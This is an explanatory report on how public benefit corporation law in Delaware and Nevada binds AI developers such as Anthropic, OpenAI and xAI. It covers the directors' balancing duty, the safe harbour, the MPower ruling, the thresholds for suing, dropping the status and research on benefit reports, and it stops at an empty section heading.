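# Public benefit corporation status at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI: what it binds and what it reveals about beliefs in AI catastrophe

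## What a public benefit corporation is, and why AI companies chose the form

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh against shareholders' returns. Delaware, the legal home of many of the largest American companies, has offered the form since 2013, and Nevada has a version called a benefit corporation. Three leading AI developers have used one or the other. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been a PBC since 2021 and stayed one when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, turned its for-profit arm into a PBC in October 2025. xAI, which Elon Musk started in 2023 and which makes the chatbot Grok, began as a Nevada benefit corporation but had given up the status by May 2024.

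Ebrahim argues in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* that OpenAI's change of form is a test case for how society oversees organisations that could do both enormous good and catastrophic harm. Directors who take the risk of catastrophe seriously have a reason to want the freedom to refuse profitable but dangerous projects. The law determines how much freedom public benefit corporation status gives them, and how firmly it holds them to a public purpose when that purpose conflicts with profit. How much anyone can infer about the beliefs of a company's leaders from its choice of form depends on both.

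### Directors, shareholders and the charter

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a separate person, so it can own property, sign contracts, borrow and sue. Founders create one by filing a charter with a state. The charter sets out the company's name, its purpose and the kinds of shares it may issue, and is formally called the certificate of incorporation in Delaware and the articles in Nevada. People who buy shares become shareholders, or stockholders in Delaware's statutes. They gain when the company pays dividends or the shares rise in value, and they elect a board of directors.

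Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute makes the board responsible for running the company or supervising the people who do, according to *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law. Directors set long-term plans and hire and fire the top executives, while shareholders vote directly on only some major transactions. A shareholder who dislikes a decision can vote against the directors at the next election, sell the shares, or go to court.

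In court, the shareholder must show that the directors broke a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty owed by people who manage what belongs to others. Directors of Delaware corporations owe duties of loyalty and care. Loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its shareholders rather than for themselves, so a director may not push through an unfair deal with a business he or she owns. Care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Neither duty allows directors to break the law for profit, but within the law they must seek the best outcome for shareholders, which can be a problem for a company that also wants to serve the public.

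### The limit on other aims: eBay v. Newmark

The best-known illustration is a dispute over craigslist, the classified advertising site. Craigslist was a for-profit corporation, but its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, ran it largely as a community service. It sold no advertising to other companies and charged only for job postings in certain cities and apartment listings in New York. In 2004 the auction company eBay paid $32 million for the 28.4% stake of a third shareholder, who had been pressing for more profit. The seller received $16 million of this, and Newmark and Buckmaster received $8 million each.

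In June 2007 eBay launched a rival classifieds site in the United States, as its agreement with the other shareholders allowed. Newmark and Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its shares, and eBay refused. On January 1, 2008, acting as directors, the two men adopted three measures. The first was a rights plan, or poison pill, which makes it ruinously expensive for someone to buy more than a set amount of shares. This one also made eBay's existing shares harder to sell. The second staggered the election of directors, so that eBay could no longer choose one by itself. The third offered stockholders one new share for every five on which they gave craigslist a right of first refusal. Newmark and Buckmaster accepted the offer, but eBay declined, and it sued after its stake fell to 24.9%.

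Newmark and Buckmaster defended the pill as protection for craigslist's public-service culture. They argued that after their deaths their heirs might sell to eBay, which would try to extract more money from the site. Chandler (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery judge in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster*, rejected this defence. He ruled that directors may promote other interests only if doing so eventually produces value for stockholders. Because the two men had chosen a for-profit form and accepted millions from eBay, they owed eBay an effort to promote the company's value: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." Chandler cancelled the pill and the share offer but let the staggered board stand.

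The ruling is narrower than its most quoted sentence suggests. Directors who adopt a poison pill face a stricter test than usual, since they must show that they reasonably saw a threat and responded in proportion. Chandler also found as fact that Newmark and Buckmaster had acted to punish eBay for competing and had presented this as concern for culture. eBay had not asked the court to make craigslist charge for its listings, and the court did not do so. Newmark and Buckmaster lost because they tried to bind all future owners to a policy of forgoing profit, over an investor's objection. Chandler wrote that nobody would have been there to object if they had been the only stockholders affected, but AI developers that depend on outside capital have other investors who could object.

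### The business judgment rule

Courts review most board decisions under the business judgment rule, not the stricter test. If a majority of the directors have no conflicting interest, and they decide with care and in good faith, a court will not second-guess them, even when the decision turns out badly. To show a lack of care, a plaintiff normally has to prove gross negligence, meaning a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. A charter may free directors from paying damages even for gross negligence, but not for disloyalty.

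Under the business judgment rule, a court will leave alone any rational judgment by directors that charitable gifts, higher pay or a particular culture will eventually benefit stockholders. Chandler accepted this deference in the craigslist case. Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care*, a law-school text, describes a New York case in which the court absolved the directors of American Express after they passed up a tax benefit worth $80 million in today's money with no convincing gain in return. In an opinion on the Walt Disney Company's board, a Delaware court called liability for breaching the duty of care rare, but took seriously a complaint alleging that the directors had exercised no business judgment at all.

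The board of an ordinary Delaware company could therefore hold back a risky AI model for a year and explain that an accident would ruin the business. A court would very probably uphold that decision. Directors are in a harder position when they cannot or will not justify the delay as good for the business, and admit that stockholders will lose permanently so that other people may gain.

A takeover bid can force directors to choose between the shareholders' interest and the public's. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum. But he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, refusing would have breached their duty. Directors of a PBC could also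 have weighed the public's interest, though they could still have sold.

### The benefit corporation

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions define a PBC as a for-profit corporation intended to produce a public benefit and to operate responsibly and sustainably. A public benefit can be almost any good effect, or reduction of a bad one, on people or causes other than the stockholders in their role as stockholders. The statute's examples include art, religion, medicine and technology. Each company chooses its own benefit and writes it into its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, gives its benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors must balance the chosen benefit against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of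 the people the company materially affects, but they have wide discretion in how they do so.

Maryland created the first version of the form. The Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 690* (2010) passed the Senate 44 to 0 and the House 125 to 13, and the governor approved it on April 13, 2010, about five months before the craigslist ruling. B Lab, a nonprofit that promotes socially minded business, drafted the original text with the lawyer William H. Clark Jr., according to the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Maryland’s Benefit Corporation*. The law's supporters were concerned about shareholder lawsuits and unwanted sales. Brian Feldman, who introduced the bill in the House, told Capital News Service, in *Maryland legalizes socially conscious businesses* (2010), that companies could now pursue social aims without fear that their shareholders would sue. B Lab's co-founder Jay Coen Gilbert pointed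 to the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose founders said they had felt forced to sell.

Maryland required every benefit corporation to pursue a general public benefit, which the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2010) describes as a material, positive effect on society and the environment, measured against a third-party standard. Each company also had to report on its progress every year and post the report on its website, if it had one. Delaware's later law was looser. Governor Jack Markell signed it on July 17, 2013, and companies could use the form from August 1, as Delaware News reported in *Governor Markell Signs Public Benefit Corporation Legislation* (2013). A Delaware PBC names one or more specific benefits it chooses, reports to its stockholders at least once every two years, and needs no outside standard. xAI's purpose in Nevada was closer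 to Maryland's general public benefit. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* quotes it as a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole".

Unlike a nonprofit, a PBC has owners. It can sell shares and pay dividends, and it pays tax as other businesses do. Under US Internal Revenue Service rules, a federally tax-exempt charity may not let any of its net earnings benefit a private shareholder or individual. A nonprofit can own part of a PBC. OpenAI's foundation, a nonprofit, holds about a quarter of the stock in the PBC that runs OpenAI's business.

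People also confuse benefit corporations with "B Corps", partly because B Lab is behind both. A B Corp is a company that holds a private certificate from B Lab, which checks its performance against a set standard. Cooperatives and limited liability companies can earn the certificate as well as corporations. B Lab's *Benefit Corporation vs. B Corp* says that benefit corporations have no such standard to meet. A company can be one without being the other. More than 70 firms with a Delaware charter already held B Lab's certificate in 2013, before the state offered benefit corporation status.

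### What the AI companies wanted from it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and soon needed more money than a nonprofit could raise. As Ebrahim recounts, it set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it at first and more than $13 billion by 2024. Investors who added $6.6 billion in late 2024 required that their money become debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional for-profit business, in which they could own shares with no cap on profits. OpenAI could meet that condition as a PBC and still keep a mission in its charter.

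Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave mostly practical reasons when the company announced the plan in May 2025. O'Brien and Beaty (2025), in *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*, quote him calling the PBC a "more understandable structure" for a company of OpenAI's scope. More capital would also make mergers and acquisitions easier. Altman granted that a "fully normal company" might raise money more easily still, but said OpenAI did not want to be one because of its mission. Bret Taylor, who chaired the nonprofit's board, stressed that a PBC must consider its mission as well as its shareholders. Anthropic puts safety first in explaining its choice, and its filing describes the form as consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility.

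Companies make such statements to investors, employees and reporters, and have good reason to sound responsible and worth investing in. The form also appeals to firms whose leaders do not fear catastrophe. Delaware's 2013 announcement recommended it as a way to attract talent and customers and to resist short-term thinking.

### Self-binding

A charter that names a public purpose is an attempt at self-binding, or limiting one's own later choices. A saver does this by locking money in a ten-year account, and Newmark and Buckmaster did it when they tried to hold craigslist's future owners to its public-service mission. People bind themselves when they expect to be tempted, and the founders of an AI company might expect that they or their successors will one day want to release a dangerous system because it would be very profitable.

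How much a limit of this kind achieves depends partly on how tight it is. An account that allows no withdrawals for ten years is a tight limit, while a resolution to think about the future before spending is a loose one, because it permits almost any purchase. Similarly, a charter clause that forbids an act is tighter than one that requires directors to weigh the act's effects.

It also matters who can enforce the limit. The bank refuses the saver's early withdrawal, but nobody enforces a private resolution. For a company, enforcement depends largely on standing, the legal right to bring a particular lawsuit. A promise to the public is weaker if no member of the public can sue to enforce it.

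The last test is how easily someone can remove the limit. The ten-year term means little if the saver can close the account with a phone call. Likewise, a clause that a company's owners can remove at one meeting binds the company only until they choose to remove it. Craigslist's poison pill tightly restricted what eBay could do with its shares, but it failed this test because eBay, a single minority shareholder, persuaded a court to cancel it.

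### When each company took, kept or dropped the status

- 2021: Anthropic's founding year, according to Michigan Public (2026), and the year from which it has held benefit status in Delaware.
- 2023: Musk starts xAI and incorporates it in Nevada with benefit status, as MediaPost reports in *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.
- May 2024: xAI no longer has the status by May 9, according to TipRanks' *Elon Musk's xAI secretly changed its public benefit corporation status*. The company does not restore it when it later merges with X, formerly Twitter.
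- May 5, 2025: OpenAI announces that its for-profit arm will become a PBC.
- October 2025: OpenAI's for-profit arm takes the status, after an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.
- October 26, 2026: Anthropic files to sell shares to the public as a Delaware PBC.
- November 19, 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), and the company keeps the status.

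## What Delaware law requires of a benefit corporation's directors

Sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's corporation law set out its rules for PBCs. They apply to Anthropic and to OpenAI's for-profit arm, while xAI held its status under a Nevada statute. Under section 361, a PBC remains an ordinary Delaware corporation except where the other sections add or change something. Its directors still owe duties of loyalty and care, and its stockholders still elect them.

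### Naming the benefit

Section 362 requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter and to identify itself as a PBC in the charter's heading. None of the eight sections assigns a state official to decide whether the benefit is worthwhile or whether the company is achieving it.

A PBC must also disclose its status to investors on share certificates and in notices of stockholder meetings. The original 2013 act, the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 47*, also required every PBC to include "public benefit corporation" or an abbreviation in its name. Under the current Delaware Code, a company may leave this out if it notifies the people to whom it issues shares, and it need not notify them in a registered public offering.

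A broadly worded public benefit leaves directors a lot of room. If the charter promises to develop AI for the good of humanity, a board can defend releasing a model early by arguing that it will speed up medical research, or delaying it by arguing that it might help a criminal. A company may write a narrower or stricter clause, as OpenAI did for safety decisions, but the statute does not require this.

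### The balancing requirement

The central rule is the balancing requirement in section 365(a). The board must manage the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter. When an AI developer decides whether to release a model, the stockholders' interest is mostly the expected profit. The people affected include users, workers who might lose their jobs and strangers whom the model might harm. The benefit depends on the charter's wording.

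The statute does not rank or weight these interests, or set a minimum that each must receive. Two boards with the same charter and evidence could therefore make opposite decisions about the same model and both comply.

Under Section 365(b), a PBC director owes no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. A charter commitment to benefit humanity therefore doesn't give members of the public a claim against the directors for balancing interests badly. Someone injured by a product can still sue the company for negligence, as they could any other business.

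The same subsection gives directors a legal protection known as a safe harbour. When a decision involves the balancing requirement, the law treats a director as having met their fiduciary duties to stockholders and the corporation if the director was informed, had no conflicting interest, and did not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Section 365(c) mainly concerns damages. A charter can free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. For this purpose, 365(c) does not count a director's failure to balance the required interests as bad faith or disloyalty, unless the director has a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. A PBC with the usual charter clause therefore shields directors without conflicts from damages even if they never balanced those interests.

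That protection became automatic only in 2020. Before then, a PBC had to write it into its charter, as the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger explains in *2020 Proposed Amendments to the General Corporation Law* (2020). The same amendments provided that a director's stock ownership does not by itself create a conflict of interest in balancing decisions, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. Without this rule, a stockholder could have accused almost any founder or executive on a board of a conflict of interest for having a personal stake in profit.

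### The first court ruling

No Delaware court ruled on what these provisions require of directors for thirteen years, until July 29, 2026, although the law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, the Court of Chancery judge Cook (2026) dismissed a suit by stockholders of MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students.

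At the start of 2025, MPower was short of cash. Its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million by January 31. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, already owned 25.5% of its stock and nearly $109 million of its debt. They offered $20 million in new financing if they could also convert the debt into stock at $2.04 a share, a price they later raised to $2.25. MPower's last financing round, in 2021, had valued the stock at $15.50 a share. The conversion would raise the funds' stake to nearly 85%.

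MPower's board gave the decision to a committee of three directors who had no interest in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, and the adviser invited rival offers. Two groups of stockholders, who together owned more than half the company, objected and asked for a vote. The board never held one, and the committee approved the deal in March.

The stockholders who sued said the committee should have looked harder for a better offer. In an ordinary company they could have relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware case. Under *Revlon*, directors who sell control of a company must seek the best price reasonably available, and a court examines their conduct more closely than under the business judgment rule.

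Cook distinguished the standard of conduct, which describes what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is the test a court uses to decide whether they did it. Earlier cases had often conflated the two. He held that *Revlon*'s duty to get the best price cannot be the standard of conduct for a PBC, because section 365(a) requires the directors to weigh other interests as well. The closer examination might still apply as a standard of review, under which the court would decide whether the directors' balancing was reasonable. Cook did not decide whether it applied, because the safe harbour already protected the committee.

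The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee members had no conflict of interest and had not been grossly negligent. Cook found that the complaint would fail even under a stricter test of reasonableness, because it alleged only that the directors had not learned enough about the price, which concerns one of the three interests they had to balance. On the last condition, he read the phrase about ordinary, sound judgment as referring to corporate waste. Directors commit waste only if they give away company assets for essentially nothing, and MPower had received money it badly needed.

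In a later brief, the plaintiffs also argued that the committee had done no balancing. Cook replied that a brief cannot add to a complaint and that the plaintiffs had offered no supporting facts. He noted that they could have asked for the company's internal records under section 220 of the corporation law but had chosen not to.

The committee therefore won without having to show that it had considered international students. But it won in large part because the plaintiffs made concessions and their complaint barely discussed the public benefit. A better-prepared suit could turn out differently, and the Delaware Supreme Court, which hears appeals from the Court of Chancery, could read the safe harbour more narrowly.

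### The benefit report

Section 366 requires a PBC to give its stockholders a benefit report at least every two years, which they can use as a starting point for judging whether directors are balancing the three interests. The report must set out the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit and the interests of affected people, and its standards for measuring progress. It must also give factual information based on those standards and assess the company's success in meeting the objectives.

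The board chooses the objectives and the standards, and the company assesses its own results. An AI company could make advancing safety research an objective, measure progress by the number of papers its staff publish, and report success in a year when it released a model that its testers thought unsafe. Section 366 sets no penalty for a vague or missing report.

*New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (Goodwin, 2020) lists outside evaluations, special benefit directors or officers, and public annual reports among the requirements beyond Delaware's that many other states impose. A Delaware benefit corporation can report more often, publish its reports or use an outside standard, and can write any of these commitments into its charter or bylaws. Otherwise, it owes the report only to its stockholders, though a listed company with many thousands of stockholders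 would find it hard to keep the report secret.

The law professor Stavros Gadinis thinks Anthropic most needs to improve its monitoring. Gadinis (2026) points out that in corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew of the failures well before outsiders did. A report that insiders write every two years does little to change that. Stockholders may learn more from a records request under section 220, which requires no minimum shareholding, but they need a proper purpose and some idea of what to ask for.

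### Who may sue

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Under section 367, they must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

The 2013 version allowed stockholders above the threshold to bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on behalf of the corporation, which receives any damages. It left some doubt about whether smaller stockholders could sue in their own names. Delaware General Assembly's *HB 341* (2020) removed that doubt by applying the threshold to every kind of suit over balancing.

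In a large private company the threshold is enormous. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic picks Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs to lead IPO*, put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion in June 2026, when it was still private:

0.02 × $965 billion = $19.3 billion

An employee with $10 million of stock would have needed 1,929 colleagues with holdings of the same size to join the suit. In practice only founders and the biggest investors could have sued, and those investors had more reason than most to favour profit.

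Anthropic's listing in November changed this. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Makes Wall Street History*, gives an offer price of $83 a share and a total value of about $1.5 trillion, counting shares the company may still issue. Two per cent of that would be about $30 billion, so the lower limit of $2 million applies:

$2,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 24,100 shares

A thousand people with 25 shares each, costing $2,075 a person, would meet the $2 million threshold. At the first trade's price of $111.50, the threshold falls to about 17,940 shares. The $2 million threshold applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million, because 2% of such a company is worth more than $2 million.

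A pension fund, a group of employees or a campaign group with a modest budget can now meet the threshold at Anthropic, but the other rules on derivative suits still apply. Section 327 requires a plaintiff to have owned stock at the time of the disputed decision, so a campaigner who buys shares only after a dangerous release cannot bring such a suit over it.

The MPower plaintiffs owned nearly 30% of the company, and Cook had no reason to discuss section 367. No court has had to decide, for example, which complaints count as suits to enforce the balancing requirement and which are ordinary claims that any stockholder may bring.

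### An imagined suit over a risky model

Suppose a listed Delaware PBC is worth $1.5 trillion and its charter commits it to safe AI for the benefit of humanity. Its directors are considering a new model that should earn $5 billion in profit. The company's testers estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model will contribute to a disaster that would destroy the company and cost other people $10 trillion.

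For the stockholders, the expected loss from a disaster is a thousandth of $1.5 trillion, or $1.5 billion, so releasing the model still leaves them $3.5 billion ahead on average. For everyone else, the expected loss is a thousandth of $10 trillion, or $10 billion. This board votes to release the model, but a board that gave a dollar of harm to strangers the same weight as a dollar of profit would refuse, unless the model had other large benefits.

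If a resident of a city that the disaster might strike asked a court to stop the release on the grounds that the board had failed to balance the interests the statute lists, the court would dismiss the claim, because under section 365(b) the directors owe the resident no such duty. The resident would have to sue under some other law that the company had broken.

A group of stockholders with 30,000 shares then sues. At $83 each, the shares are worth $2.49 million, which satisfies section 367. The suit would probably be derivative, so the group must have owned stock when the board voted. Court rules also require the group either to ask the board to bring the claim itself or to show that asking would be futile. The group can establish futility by showing that the directors face a serious risk of personal liability, but section 365(c) makes that difficult because directors without a conflict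 of interest will rarely have to pay damages for failing to balance.

If the suit survives, the court considers the safe harbour, starting with whether the directors had a conflict of interest. Owning shares in the company does not normally count as one. A director would be in a weaker position if they had been promised a personal bonus for launching the model by a certain date, or if they owned a firm that would profit from the launch.

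The court next asks whether the directors were informed, and the plaintiffs have their best chance on this question. If the board read the testers' estimate, questioned the testers and recorded its reasons, the plaintiffs will almost certainly lose. If the board looked only at sales forecasts and never asked for the safety results, the plaintiffs have a real argument. They would probably have to prove gross negligence, because a product launch is not a sale of control. They would need facts from inside the company to do so, and the MPower case shows the risk of suing without first requesting the records.

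Last, the court asks whether the decision was one that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Under Cook's reading, this means waste, or giving something away for nothing, and here the company expects to earn $5 billion. Many people would say that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster fails the test, but waste comes from cases about one-sided exchanges and fits badly with a decision that would mainly harm outsiders. A later judge might read section 365(b) to cover more than waste when the danger is extreme, but the plaintiffs could not count on it.

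Even a plaintiff who defeats the safe harbour may get little. Damages are unlikely because of section 365(c), and in a derivative suit they would go to the company, not to anyone the model had harmed. An order to stop the release would help much more, but it would have to come quickly. The MPower plaintiffs sued in August 2025 and asked for a fast hearing, but the court refused, and the case ended almost a year later.

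If the board had instead refused to release the model and investors had sued over the lost $5 billion, the same safe harbour would protect the directors, provided they were informed and had no conflict of interest. They could admit that stockholders were $3.5 billion worse off on average and that the board had chosen to spare other people a larger expected loss. Directors of an ordinary company would have to argue that caution would benefit stockholders in the end.

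### Is balancing a duty or a permission?

Lawyers read section 365 in two ways. One reading is that it imposes a mandatory duty. Section 365(a) provides that the board "shall" manage the company in a way that balances the three interests, and the legislature's summary of the 2020 bill refers to a requirement on PBCs. Cook wrote that PBC directors must balance the interests, and the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) summarised his ruling as holding that they "can and must balance" them. A board that openly ignored its public benefit would break the law, as would one that ignored its stockholders.

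Critics say the law in effect only permits directors to pursue the public benefit, and protects them whichever way they decide. In a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware about OpenAI's restructuring, the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2025) called the obligation to pursue the public benefit "toothless in practice". The letter said that only significant stockholders could enforce it, and that no reported case in more than a decade showed that any had. The signatories included Michael Dorff, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who has written a book about becoming a PBC.

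The group wanted the attorneys general to impose stricter terms on OpenAI, so it had reason to stress the weaknesses of the default law, but the MPower ruling supports its account. The first suit to test the safe harbour failed at the earliest stage, and its plaintiffs wanted a better price, so there was still no example of stockholders enforcing a public benefit. Lawyers who advise companies describe directors' protection from such suits as an advantage. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that an informed board with no conflict of interest and a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". Richards, Layton & Finger, in *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs*, call section 365(b) a statutory business judgment rule.

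Cook's distinction between conduct and review explains most of the disagreement. Balancing is mandatory as a standard of conduct, but a court will do little about a board that balances badly. A director who is worried about a release can remind the others that the law requires them to consider the public. Directors who care only about profit have little to fear from a court if their lawyers keep careful minutes.

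*Not For Private Gain* also warned that a director chosen by OpenAI's nonprofit would have to weigh profit like any other director, and might conclude that the law required putting profit first in a particular case. The nonprofit could dismiss that director, but the replacement would have the same duty. This danger seems smaller after the MPower case, because if courts will not second-guess a board that favours profit, they should not second-guess one that favours the mission. The letter's main complaint still holds, since a default PBC charter permits directors to favour the mission but does not require them to.

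### When a buyer makes an offer

The permission makes the greatest difference when someone offers to buy the company. When stockholders are about to sell all their shares for cash, directors of an ordinary corporation can no longer defend a decision as good for stockholders in the long run, because the stockholders will have no stake in the company's future.

In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Gadinis gave Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter as an example. An ordinary board can reject a bid if it reasonably believes the company is worth more than the bidder will pay. Twitter's directors could not easily claim this because the bid was so far above their advisers' valuation, and they could not reject it on the grounds that the sale would harm public debate.

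Suppose one bidder offers $44 billion for such a company and plans to dismiss the staff who deal with abuse, while another offers $40 billion and promises to keep them. Directors of an ordinary corporation who have decided to sell for cash must take the higher bid if both are equally certain to go through. Cook quotes Leo Strine, later Delaware's chief justice, who wrote in 2014 that money for stockholders is then the only aim the board may consider. Directors of a PBC could accept the lower bid, even though stockholders would receive $4 billion less. The safe harbour would protect the directors if they had informed themselves and had no conflict of interest.

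If an advanced AI company were for sale, its directors could prefer a buyer who would keep its safety team, or refuse to sell. They would be equally free to take the higher bid, after considering the public's interest and deciding that the price outweighed it.

Courts may still review how a PBC's board conducted a sale. Cook mentions a suggestion by the lawyer Frederick Alexander and co-authors that a court might ask whether directors made reasonable efforts to get the greatest total value from a sale, then defer to them on how to divide it between stockholders and the public. Under that approach, directors could give up $4 billion for a public purpose but could not lose it through a careless search for buyers.

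### Dropping the status

A company can stop being a PBC by amending its charter or by merging into a company that is not one. Sections 361 to 368 no longer require a special vote for either. An amendment follows the ordinary procedure in section 242. The board must first propose the change, and Open Casebook explains that stockholders cannot start the process themselves. Holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must then approve it. According to the text in LegalFix's *Section 242*, a majority of any class of stock entitled to a separate vote must also approve.

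Dropping benefit corporation status requires a majority of all voting shares, including those whose owners do not vote. In a company with 100 million voting shares, a proposal to drop the status needs more than 50 million votes. It would fail with 45 million votes for and 15 million against, even though it had 75% of the votes cast.

The rules used to be stricter. Legislators lowered the bar in 2015 and again in 2020.

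| Period | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to stop being one |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2015 | 90% of every class of stock, including non-voting stock | Two-thirds of every class, including non-voting stock |
| 2015 to 2020 | Two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock | Two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock |
| Since 2020 | A majority of the outstanding voting stock | A majority of the outstanding voting stock |

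Under the 2013 rules, anyone who held more than a third of a single class of stock could stop a company from giving up benefit corporation status, even if those shares carried no vote on anything else. Between 2015 and 2020, opponents in a company with 100 million voting shares needed just over 33 million votes to block the change, and today they need 50 million.

Legislators had required the high votes to protect investors from a sudden change in what directors owed them, according to Richards, Layton & Finger. Stockholders who opposed a company's conversion to a PBC could also make it buy them out at a fair value set by a court, which made private companies reluctant to convert. As interest in sustainable business grew, the state came to see these protections as obstacles. The 2020 bill removed the special vote requirements and the special buyout right, which made PBC status easier both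 to adopt and to drop. It passed the House by 40 to 1 and the Senate by 21 to 0.

People outside the company have no vote on dropping the status, and no state official has to approve it under these provisions. The company is still a PBC when its directors propose the amendment, so they presumably have to balance the three interests in deciding whether to propose it. The safe harbour would presumably cover that decision.

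The Delaware Code's history notes show no change to the rules on conversion, directors' duties or lawsuits since 2020. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 353* (2026), which took effect in August 2026, amended section 242, but only to clarify the votes needed to change the number of shares a company may issue. The bill's other changes concern dissolving companies and reviving nonstock corporations.

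The ordinary majority vote is a minimum. A company that wants its public purpose to last can require a larger majority in its charter, or give a particular class of stock a veto over any change.

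## How benefit corporations outside AI have used the status

Thousands of companies, including insurers, shoemakers and food producers, became benefit corporations before any leading AI developer did. Researchers have studied whether these companies publish the reports the law requires and how easily they raise money.

### Missing benefit reports

Reporting is the easiest duty for an outsider to check, because most states with a benefit corporation law, unlike Delaware, make companies post the report on their websites. Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, studied the 123 benefit corporations formed in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia by the end of 2012. By July 2014, 23 of them had dissolved, merged or become inactive. Of the 100 still active, 76 had websites, and Murray searched every page of each site. Murray also tried to contact the 24 without websites, sending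 all the messages within one week so that managers could not hear about the project and hurriedly write a report.

Eight of the 100 active companies had a report. Two of the 24 companies without a website replied, and both said they had never produced a report. Excluding the 22 that did not answer raises the reporting rate only to about 10%. Murray had expected a rate between 30% and 60%.

Some managers may not have known the rules. One told Murray that the company had not reported because it had no revenue yet, although the statutes make no exception for that. The firms were also young, and a large company with its own lawyers would be less likely to overlook the duty to report. But a company that knew the rules had little to fear from breaking them, because none of the four states required companies to file the report with a public office or set an express penalty for failing to write one.

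A larger study five years later had a similar result. Wilburn and Wilburn (2019), in *Benefit Corporations*, looked for reports on the websites of 1,530 companies that B Lab and the state of Minnesota had identified. Most had published none, and many had no website. The companies with excellent reports either had focused on social responsibility before taking the status or held B Lab's private certificate.

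Neither study measures compliance in Delaware, where a PBC with no report on its website may be obeying the law.

Minnesota is stricter. Benefit corporations there must file a report with the state every year, and one that misses the spring deadline loses its status at once, according to the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Public Benefit Corporation Information*. Filing costs $35 by mail, and getting the status back costs $540. Connor, in *Case Studies in Industry Self-Regulation*, calls Minnesota the only state that effectively enforces reporting.

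The threat of losing the status makes companies that want to keep it file reports, but it doesn't make those reports useful. Lucas, Scheve and Gehman (2026), in *Mandatory ambiguity*, used a language model to score every report that Minnesota benefit corporations filed from 2016 to 2024 on a five-part quality scale. They found that certification by B Lab, a private body, made reports longer and better, which partly made up for the statute's failure to enforce quality.

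### Lawsuits over the public benefit

Neglect of directors' duty to balance profit against other interests is much harder to observe than a missing report, because a board that never considered the public may make the same decisions as one that considered it and chose profit. Researchers can count how often someone holds directors accountable for neglecting the duty, but not how often directors neglect it. Stockholders had not yet enforced a public benefit in any reported Delaware case when Cook dismissed the MPower suit in July 2026.

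Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy*, thought suits accusing a benefit corporation's board of favouring profit were unlikely. The people most likely to complain are outsiders, but only stockholders can sue, and they would be asking a court to direct their own money to others. A stockholder who did sue would face the business judgment rule, which, as *A Strong First Step* (2026) points out, shields directors of benefit corporations who neglect the public just as it shields directors of ordinary companies who neglect profit.

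Dorff and colleagues found that state officials were not enforcing even the requirement to write a report. An attorney general may step in when a company is well known, but the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026) expresses doubt that smaller companies that drift from their missions would attract the same attention.

Dorff later concluded, in a book about PBCs, that the statutes are "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools". In his view, the status helps people who already want to serve a purpose but does little to restrain others. Joo (2026), in *A Response to Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation by Michael Dorff*, agrees with this description but judges the statutes more harshly for it.

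### What venture investors paid

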